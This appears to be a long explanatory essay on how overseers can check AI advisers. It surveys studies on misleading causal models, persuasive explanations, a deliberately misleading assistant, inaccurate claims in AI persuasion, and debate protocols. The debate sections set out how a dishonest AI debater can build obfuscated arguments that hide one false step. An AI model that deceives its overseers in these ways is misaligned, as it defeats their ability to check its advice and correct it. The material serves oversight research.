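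Their example concerns an employee deciding whether to get an MBA. Suppose the degree has no effect on earnings, but people with more ability and better social skills are more likely to get one and also tend to earn more. A business school draws attention to a third factor, work experience. Overall, experience is unrelated to having an MBA, but the two are related among people with similar earnings. Only one causal diagram containing just the degree, experience and earnings matches this pattern, and in it both the degree and experience raise earnings. An employee who reasons carefully from this accurate data therefore wrongly concludes that an MBA raises earnings.

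The employer now tries to correct the mistake by saying that ability affects both the degree and earnings. This isn't enough, because among people of equal ability, social skills still connect the two, and the employee can explain that connection by supposing that the degree raises earnings. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that an adviser can often establish a causal link by revealing one or two well-chosen factors, but refuting one requires revealing every common cause. They also prove that this kind of receiver will never accept a causal direction opposite to the true one, which puts some limit on the deception.

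For an overseer, the causes missing from the AI adviser's probability model are errors of omission. The model would fit any new records of graduates as well as it fits the old ones, so checking it against new records would not reveal the mistake. Holding a lottery that offers to pay for the degree, then comparing the winners' later earnings with the losers', would reveal it.

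## Explanations and figures: informing or persuading

The explanations in Barron and Fries's experiments added just two numbers to a claim, whereas AI advisers usually give explanations that run to paragraphs. Researchers have recently measured how such paragraphs affect people who can't easily check the answer. An explanation informs people if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and merely persuades them if it makes them accept more of both.

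### Exam answers that few people could check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates eight maths, physics or chemistry problems each from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The AI system DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems. They earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether an answer was right.

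The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the AI's answers. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation: the reasoning trace (the text the AI writes while working on a problem), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. DeepSeek-R1 gave the answers, and a different AI system, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

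| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw traces judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments both make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments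 really help people tell the difference.

Two-sided arguments still look like the best choice for an overseer whose main job is to catch wrong advice, because the group given them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But the evidence is thin, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The fall from 54.2 to 46.9 percent is a difference of about seven judgments, which could easily be chance. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

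Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces. Yet the one-sided arguments, which people found the most helpful, came from an AI system that hadn't produced the answers, so they were an extreme case of explanations detached from the reasoning behind an answer.

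Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, and 55.8 percent of their judgments were right. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and were right 66.7 percent of the time. Most of the answers whose traces they called unhelpful were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a useful warning. An AI adviser that tidied its working into a neat calculation might remove that warning.

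### Errors planted in the reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning, whereas Palod's participants had to judge the answer. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had an AI system write step-by-step reasoning that ended in a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. They then planted errors in some of the reasoning. An omission removed a premise or a step, a contradiction made the reasoning conflict with itself, and a hallucination added something that wasn't in the picture or the text.

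Each of the 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the AI system to make similar judgments.

| Planted error | Reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
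| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Even the 39.4 percent for omissions is probably too high, since 15.5 percent of people reported an error when the researchers had planted none. If the same share would have reported an error regardless, only about 28 percent noticed the omission, compared with 63 percent for contradictions.

Omissions also did little to reduce agreement or trust. Across the whole study, people who trusted the AI system more were less likely to report an error (correlation −0.45). Some of this is healthy, because people who find an error should trust the system less. More worryingly, the correlation could also arise because people who miss an error go on trusting the answer, or because people who like the verdict don't look for errors.

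Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a hard case because readers can't check the verdict against a known fact. But their task was easier than an overseer's in another way, because the picture and text on the screen gave participants the information to notice what the reasoning had skipped. An overseer reading the pump calculation sees nothing about yesterday's inspection. However, the participants were crowd workers, and an engineer checking a pump might do better.

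Handing the job to another AI system may not solve the problem. AI systems given the same task caught contradictions and hallucinations with high accuracy but were much less reliable on omissions. Omissions were also the most common type of error in untampered reasoning from six AI systems.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39 percent. They had no clear effect on agreement or trust, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. A probability model leaves less room for such phrases, which is a modest advantage, but a figure such as 0.75 given alone also leaves out hedges such as "perhaps".

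### Persuasive explanations of ordinary predictions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

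The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. Neutral explanations increased this most clearly, so an explanation apparently doesn't need persuasive language to increase reliance on an AI. The extremely persuasive ones, full of exaggerated language, had less effect and slowed people down.

An unplanned follow-up analysis suggests why accuracy stayed flat. When people saw explanations, they followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the one for correct predictions. This happened even though they learned the right answer after every case, feedback that many overseers never get.

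### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how much such feedback matters. In three of their experiments, students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four discussions, it always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student.

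The table shows how often students switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question. Some had learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others had not.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Very unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
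| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The results in the top two rows look more dramatic than they are, because students were so unsure that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. The results in the bottom two rows are harder to dismiss, because these students were right and 95 percent confident on average. Without feedback, nearly half of them still switched from the correct answer to the assistant's, even though it had already been wrong four times. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could be chance, so the assistant's record seems not to have mattered unless students learned the correct answers.

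Many institutions would struggle to provide such feedback, even for routine work like pump maintenance. A plant that shuts down every pump its AI adviser warns about will never learn how many would have kept running.

The students who got feedback could tell that the always-wrong assistant was unreliable, but not why. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the assistant to mislead the students. An overseer who finds a wrong likelihood ratio in a probability model faces the same difficulty, because the ratio looks the same whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

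Jones and colleagues also compared these conversations with giving students only the assistant's answer. On the fifth question, when the student was confident in a correct answer and the assistant disagreed, conversation changed students' minds 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the answer alone. From this result alone, the arguments would seem only to mislead.

The first four questions give a more encouraging picture. Among students without feedback, the assistant had these success rates when it disagreed with them:

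| | Assistant was right | Assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare answer | 25% | 32% |

Conversation raised acceptance of correct answers by 56 points and of wrong answers by 16. The arguments therefore informed students as well as persuading them, though this comparison too was exploratory. Students had strong views about most of these questions, which may have helped them recognize a good argument. But people usually seek advice on questions they are unsure about, and when students were very unsure, the assistant was about as successful at persuading them of false answers as of true ones.

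The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone got feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the humans 65 percent. On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 percent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 percent of the time, respectively. Arguing for the truth seems to have helped the humans more than it helped GPT-5, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

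### Counting the claims

A probability model makes many specific claims in a small space, and the largest study of AI persuasion suggests that this density may itself be persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). Participants talked with one of 19 AI systems, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

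The AI systems worked from one of eight instructions. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions the most, by 10.6 points. An instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted them by 8.3 points, and one to reframe the issue in moral terms shifted them less. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in the conversations. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the variations they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. But they didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so some other feature of fact-heavy messages could explain part of the link.

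The study also assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them as accurate. The share tended to fall when the AI systems became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Only 62 percent of its claims were then accurate, down from 78 percent. Changes in training showed a similar pattern:

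| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending whichever draft reply a program predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training an AI system to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, as the researchers themselves caution. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that false ones increased persuasion. When they told one AI system to use fabricated information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more persuasive, though such a small rise makes this a weak test. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with several universities, suggests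 that AI systems may run out of reliable facts as they add more claims.

The researchers estimated that an AI system combining all the most persuasive methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average in the study was 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

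A long list of claims helps an overseer who actually checks them, because anyone who looked up three of the persuasive system's claims at random would find a false one about two times in three. A moving story has nothing comparable to look up. But participants in this study were chatting about politics for nine minutes, and nobody asked them to check anything. An overseer who found one false claim among 22 also wouldn't know whether the recommendation was wrong, and would still have to work out which claims the recommendation depends on. A probability model at least makes that easier.

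### A meaningless equation

Most of the claims in those conversations were ordinary sentences, so they can't show whether mathematical notation adds authority of its own. Meaningless mathematics is a clean way to test this, because it can't inform anyone.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research to rate the quality of two real research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

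| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gains for humanities and social science and for other fields were statistically significant. Experience of reading research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 reports. Training in mathematics may have protected them, although Eriksson notes that people with science degrees could differ from the others in some other way. The medical group was too small to support a conclusion.

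An average gain of 4.7 points out of 100 is far from the overwhelming influence that Tribe feared. The experiment also can't isolate the equation's effect, because the added sentence claimed that the researchers had built a model, and readers might have given credit for that extra work even without the symbols. And readers were rating somebody's research, with nothing at stake, rather than deciding whether to act on advice.

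### The drug advertisement and its replication

A better-known claim, that trivial graphs and formulas make people believe more strongly that a drug works, has held up less well. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University reported it in 2014. According to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014), people who saw a drug's chemical formula expected it to work for 5.9 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for people who read a description in words. Even if this result is sound, it may not apply to a probability model, because a chemical formula isn't a calculation.

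Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the chart test in four experiments with 623 participants. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. They had suspected that the original chart worked by helping people understand how effective the drug was. Their results gave this some support, but the gain in understanding was probably very small.

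The summary of their experiments mentions only charts, so it doesn't show whether the formula result holds up. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their paper as the only attempt to repeat the 2014 study and records it as failed. Another reason to be cautious about the original work is that by 2017 journals had retracted several of Wansink's other papers for problems such as duplicated material or unreliable data, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*. The 2014 paper was not among them.

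### Calculation against prose

None of these experiments compares a full probability model with a prose explanation of the same AI recommendation. Nor do the 18 studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to errors in AI advice. The review also found that none of those studies tested whether people examine some kinds of content, such as numerical claims, more closely than others.

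An overseer choosing between a page of arithmetic and a page of prose argument has little direct evidence to guide the choice. The nearest comparisons are between a bare probability and a prose explanation, discussed earlier, and between a visible formula and a hidden one, in the apartment experiments.

Blanchard and colleagues offer some guidance on what to put on either page. Citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, apparently because it makes checking easier, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that an AI system can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, and in one set of experiments it helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. For the pump, this could mean giving the maintenance record behind each likelihood ratio and stating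 that the ratios have been unreliable for pumps running at double speed.

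## Long arguments whose error cannot be located

Citing the maintenance record behind each number helps only if the overseer has time to look it up. The pump calculation has three numbers, so an overseer can check all of them. A probability model for a merger might have a thousand, and the overseer would have to check a few and trust the rest. Debate is a proposed way to choose which ones to check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each tries to show the judge the flaw in the other's argument.

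In 2020, Barnes and Christiano of OpenAI reported in *Debate update* that debate can fail even when the honest side knows the right answer. They describe obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that both sides know is there but neither can locate.

### Physics debates with human participants

Barnes and Christiano had people play the AI systems. Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that the debaters had thought a lot about physics, while the judges, recruited online, knew little. The researchers accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

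In each round, the debaters supported their answers with smaller claims, and the debate then moved to one of those claims. The judge ruled only on the last and smallest claim. If the honest debater can always direct the debate towards the flaw, following one chain of claims is enough to test the whole argument.

One question concerned a ball attached to a pole. In a simplified, invented version, the ball slides on a frictionless table while its string winds around the pole, and the question is whether the ball speeds up. It doesn't, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion. A dishonest debater could argue that the ball speeds up because its angular momentum stays constant while the string gets shorter. A physicist would quickly see that the angular momentum falls, because the string pulls towards the edge of the pole and not its centre.

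The dishonest arguments in the experiments were much harder to refute. They split each claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake. One reader of the ball debate noticed that the honest debater had doubted every component equally. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities.

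As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, for every physics question they were studying, a debater could construct a long argument whose error could not be located. But they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later wrote that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### A thousand steps, one of them false

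Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false claim F, pick a statement A that seems 50 percent likely, and assert two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose the dishonest side in a debate defends a false claim F by asserting "A" and "if A, then F", and the opponent doesn't know whether A is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. The opponent can only give each a 50 percent chance of being true. The dishonest side then defends both assertions in the same way, which produces four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is still false, and each looks 99.9 percent likely to be true.

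If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, an overseer who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. The overseer would have to check 950 steps to have a 95 percent chance.

An overseer can get some warning from the probabilities of the individual steps. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37 percent. An overseer who sees that figure knows not to rely on the conclusion, but still can't tell where the error is. In the recipe above, exactly one step must be false, so the steps aren't independent and the chance that all of them are true is zero. An overseer should therefore ask for the probability that the whole argument holds, as well as a probability for each step.

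Sound arguments can trigger the same warning. A dishonest opponent can claim that each of 1,000 true steps has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and the judge will see much the same exchange as before. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for comparison, and these had around 30 claims with less than half of each argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater on it, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. If 30 independent claims are each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 74 percent. At 96 percent each, it falls to 29 percent. Critics of multi-stage estimates make the same complaint, that multiplying many probabilities shrinks the result.

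A judge can sometimes tell that an argument is unreliable from the kind of argument it is, even if nobody can locate the error. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime. The honest side runs a standard test that shows it isn't, and proves that the test works. The dishonest side claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest side can't say which claim is false without factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. But it might persuade the judge that people can check the proof of a test much more easily than they can find factors, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence for the honest argument than for the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, but they thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

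Experts often can't explain why an argument looks suspicious. A physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have gone wrong before, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check. An AI adviser could have the same difficulty defending correct advice.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a method that avoids the problem when the argument is short enough. One AI system writes out every step in a form people can judge, its opponent points to one faulty step, and the judge checks that step. The opponent can find the fault because it can read the full argument.

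The drawback is length. If an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. Expanding only the step that the opponent disputes would reduce this to 2,000. But that makes obfuscation possible again, because an opponent that doesn't know which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong has to expand them all.

### Prover-estimator debate

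Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different solution in June 2025. Their protocol, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which corrects an error in the original theorem. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
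2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims. A rule that both sides accept determines how the truth of the claim depends on theirs.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right. It gains if the new estimates imply a change in the direction it predicted, and loses if they imply the opposite.
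5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that as the claim.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how the estimator's probability compares with the judgment.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so a dishonest estimator can't win more in the early rounds than it loses when it is caught.

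The recipe from formal logic shows how this deals with obfuscation. The estimator is given that F is false, so it assigns F a probability of zero. It assigns each of the two subclaims 50 percent and adds that exactly one of them is false, so its estimates still imply zero for F. The prover picks one subclaim and divides it again. The estimator assigns each new subclaim 75 percent, then 87.5 percent in the next round, and so on up to 99.9 percent after ten rounds. These estimates are all consistent. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't predict which way any estimate is wrong, so on average it gains nothing.

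### When small doubts add up

An estimator can also use vague doubts dishonestly, against a true claim. Whether it succeeds depends on how the prover has divided the claim.

A decomposition has stability ρ (the Greek letter rho) if small errors in the subclaims can cause only proportionately small errors in the conclusion. More precisely, suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its correct answer. However those changes are related to one another, the following must hold:

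probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

An argument with a low ρ is robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of claiming that most studies find a drug effective when two-thirds do. If there are 90 studies, 60 support the drug, and 15 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Since 15 is a quarter of 60, ρ is 4. An argument with 90 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 90, because one wrong step is enough to make it fail.

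| Argument | Wrong items needed to overturn it | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each item has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 15 | 4 | 4% |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| All 90 steps must be true | 1 | 90 | 90% |

Suppose the conclusion is true, but a dishonest estimator gives it a probability of only 20 percent, which is 80 points too low. In the stable case, the estimator's probabilities for the studies can be consistent with that figure only if at least one is wrong by 80/4, or 20 points. The prover takes that study to the judge. In the 90-step argument, the estimator can spread its doubt evenly and give each step about 99.1 percent. Each estimate is then wrong by less than one point, so the prover has nothing substantial to challenge.

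The 2025 version of the theorem defined stability using each subclaim's conditional probability given the earlier ones. Three researchers who later joined the project found this mistake and changed the definition to use each subclaim's overall probability.

### What the protocol guarantees

The first guarantee, completeness, protects honest provers. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its decomposition is stable, it can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever the estimator does, where d is the number of rounds of division. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this minimum is 1/256, on a scale where the last round is worth at most 1.

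Soundness limits dishonest provers. For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward to about:

share of questions answered correctly / ρ^(d+1)

A prover that always lies therefore earns almost nothing. Soundness holds even when the argument is unstable, but the protocol also rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments.

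These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on any one of them. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing it from the true answers. Nobody can build one that way in practice, so training would have to find it. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The 90 studies illustrate stability well, but dividing a claim into 90 parts at once would take far too much computation.

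The estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the method assumes two similar AI systems, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't answer. An institution therefore could not safely pair its most capable AI adviser with a cheaper, weaker estimator.

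### Barnes's objection

The best-known criticism comes from Beth Barnes herself, who praised the technical work in the same discussion but wrote that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought the paper's title was a bit misleading.

Irving replied, "I agree with this!" He added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see more debates with human participants and datasets designed to test for it. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked Barnes to explain, since the soundness proof seemed like real progress. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but accepting the honest arguments that look the same is hard. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples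 from 2020. Stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

Barnes's objection seems right about what debate can establish. The protocol still helps an overseer who might otherwise accept an obfuscated argument, because the overseer would instead reject some true claims that lack stable arguments, which is wasteful but less dangerous. The amount of waste depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

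Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that stable arguments could come from many independent pieces of evidence. They ask whether a human judge can tell if three given pieces of evidence are independent. The shared sensor in the pump example shows why this is difficult.

### How many judgments a debate needs

Two theoretical papers from 2026 calculate how much human judgment a debate requires. Their answers differ greatly because they make different assumptions about the debaters.

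*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other gives the location of a mistake. The judge reads the location, then checks that step against its two inputs. Identifying one step among a million takes about 20 bits, and the check takes three more. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit.

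This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistake, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. The paper lists debaters with limited power as an open problem. Judging whether a study is sound also involves much more than a single bit.

The other paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), describes a setup closer to an overseer's position. It replaces the estimator with a challenger. If the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit, the challenger points this out and wins. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

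Suppose the prover says that 60 of 90 studies support the drug, but at most half do. At least 15 of the 60 must then be misdescribed, so checking one at random exposes the false claim at least a quarter of the time. In general, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level of the argument, or 1/ρ^d over d levels. The challenger only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and doesn't need to know which one is false.

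This formula gives the number of random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of catching a false claim:

| Levels of subclaims | ρ = 4 | ρ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 149 |
| 2 | 47 | about 7,500 |
| 3 | 191 | about 374,000 |

Checking every final claim would take far longer still. If each claim splits into 90 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 729,000 final claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking for judgments can do much better. With a ρ of 4 at each of three levels, any such protocol that is right 95 percent of the time needs at least 58 judgments.

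Their protocol accepts and rejects the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate, but it has stronger guarantees. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on each question, whatever the opponent does. The protocol doesn't resolve Barnes's objection, because a sound argument that depends on every one of its steps still loses.

### Which probability models to accept

An overseer can apply the same reasoning to an AI adviser's probability model without holding a debate. Discounting either piece of evidence reverses the pump recommendation, but that fragility is acceptable in such a small model.

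A model with more inputs needs to be more robust, meaning that more of them would have to be wrong to reverse its recommendation. Suppose a model has 30 inputs and the overseer has time to check ten. If one wrong input is enough to reverse the recommendation, ten random checks have a 33 percent chance of finding it. If at least ten inputs would have to be wrong, the chance of finding at least one of them is over 99 percent. Software could estimate how many wrong inputs it would take by rerunning the model with different groups of inputs removed or changed. The overseer should choose which inputs to check only after the AI adviser has committed to the model.

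This test can miss small input errors that compound. An overseer might reasonably pass eight likelihood ratios that are each 10 percent too high, but together they inflate the odds by a factor of 1.1^8, or 2.1. That would be enough to reverse a recommendation with the pump's margin of two. The required margin should therefore grow with the number of inputs. If an overseer can't detect errors of 10 percent, a model that multiplies 30 ratios should clear its threshold by a factor of at least 1.1^30, or about 17.

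Random checks of the inputs also can't reveal structural errors or omissions. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has agreed on a correct rule for combining subclaims before the debate starts. An overseer has to examine the structure separately, which is another reason to prefer models with few levels.

A strict limit on sensitivity would lead overseers to reject some good advice. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough to verify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest reducing this loss by separating exact reasoning from uncertain evidence. Software can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a proof can safely be long and fragile. An overseer could then require robustness only from the parts of the model that depend on human judgment.

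## Adding an opponent or a checker: debate and prover-verifier games

An overseer who receives one probability model from one AI adviser is in what researchers call consultancy, where an AI argues for an answer before a judge and nobody argues back. In the pump example, the overseer had to think to ask where the evidence came from. In a debate, a second AI would win by defeating the recommendation, so it would have a reason to point out that the warning and the wear report share a sensor. It would have just as much reason to claim an overlap that doesn't exist, so debate helps only if judges accept good objections more often than bad ones.

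Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than their judges. They expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the first experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to improve people's answers to hard reading questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy in experiments where the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Another 2024 study found that when debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier success may have come from the quotations, which gave judges facts from the hidden story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play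 Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training the debaters.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, explains that the consultant in these experiments has a 50 percent chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right half the time. Most AI advisers are right more often than that, so beating consultancy doesn't show that debate beats a good adviser. Consultancy is a fairer comparison when the adviser's honesty is in doubt.

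### What an opponent did for human judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research into them. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Both groups then answered the question again.

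| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The debate group's improvement was statistically significant. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance, because the groups were so small. The changes of mind are better evidence. In debate, almost five people switched to the right answer for every one who switched to the wrong answer. In consultancy, about as many people switched in each direction, as one would expect if they tended to follow whichever statement the consultant was defending.

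Consultancy also raised confidence by 16 points without making anyone more accurate, compared with 10 points for debate. This is what sceptics worry about with a lone AI adviser, though the consultants here argued in prose, without calculations.

With debate, 42 percent of judges still chose the false statement. Debate helped most among the 45 people who began with a mistaken view of the general topic, such as believing that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, which is still worse than guessing. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58 percent of the time, not significantly better than chance, so it isn't clear that judges learn anything from a debate beyond the point in dispute.

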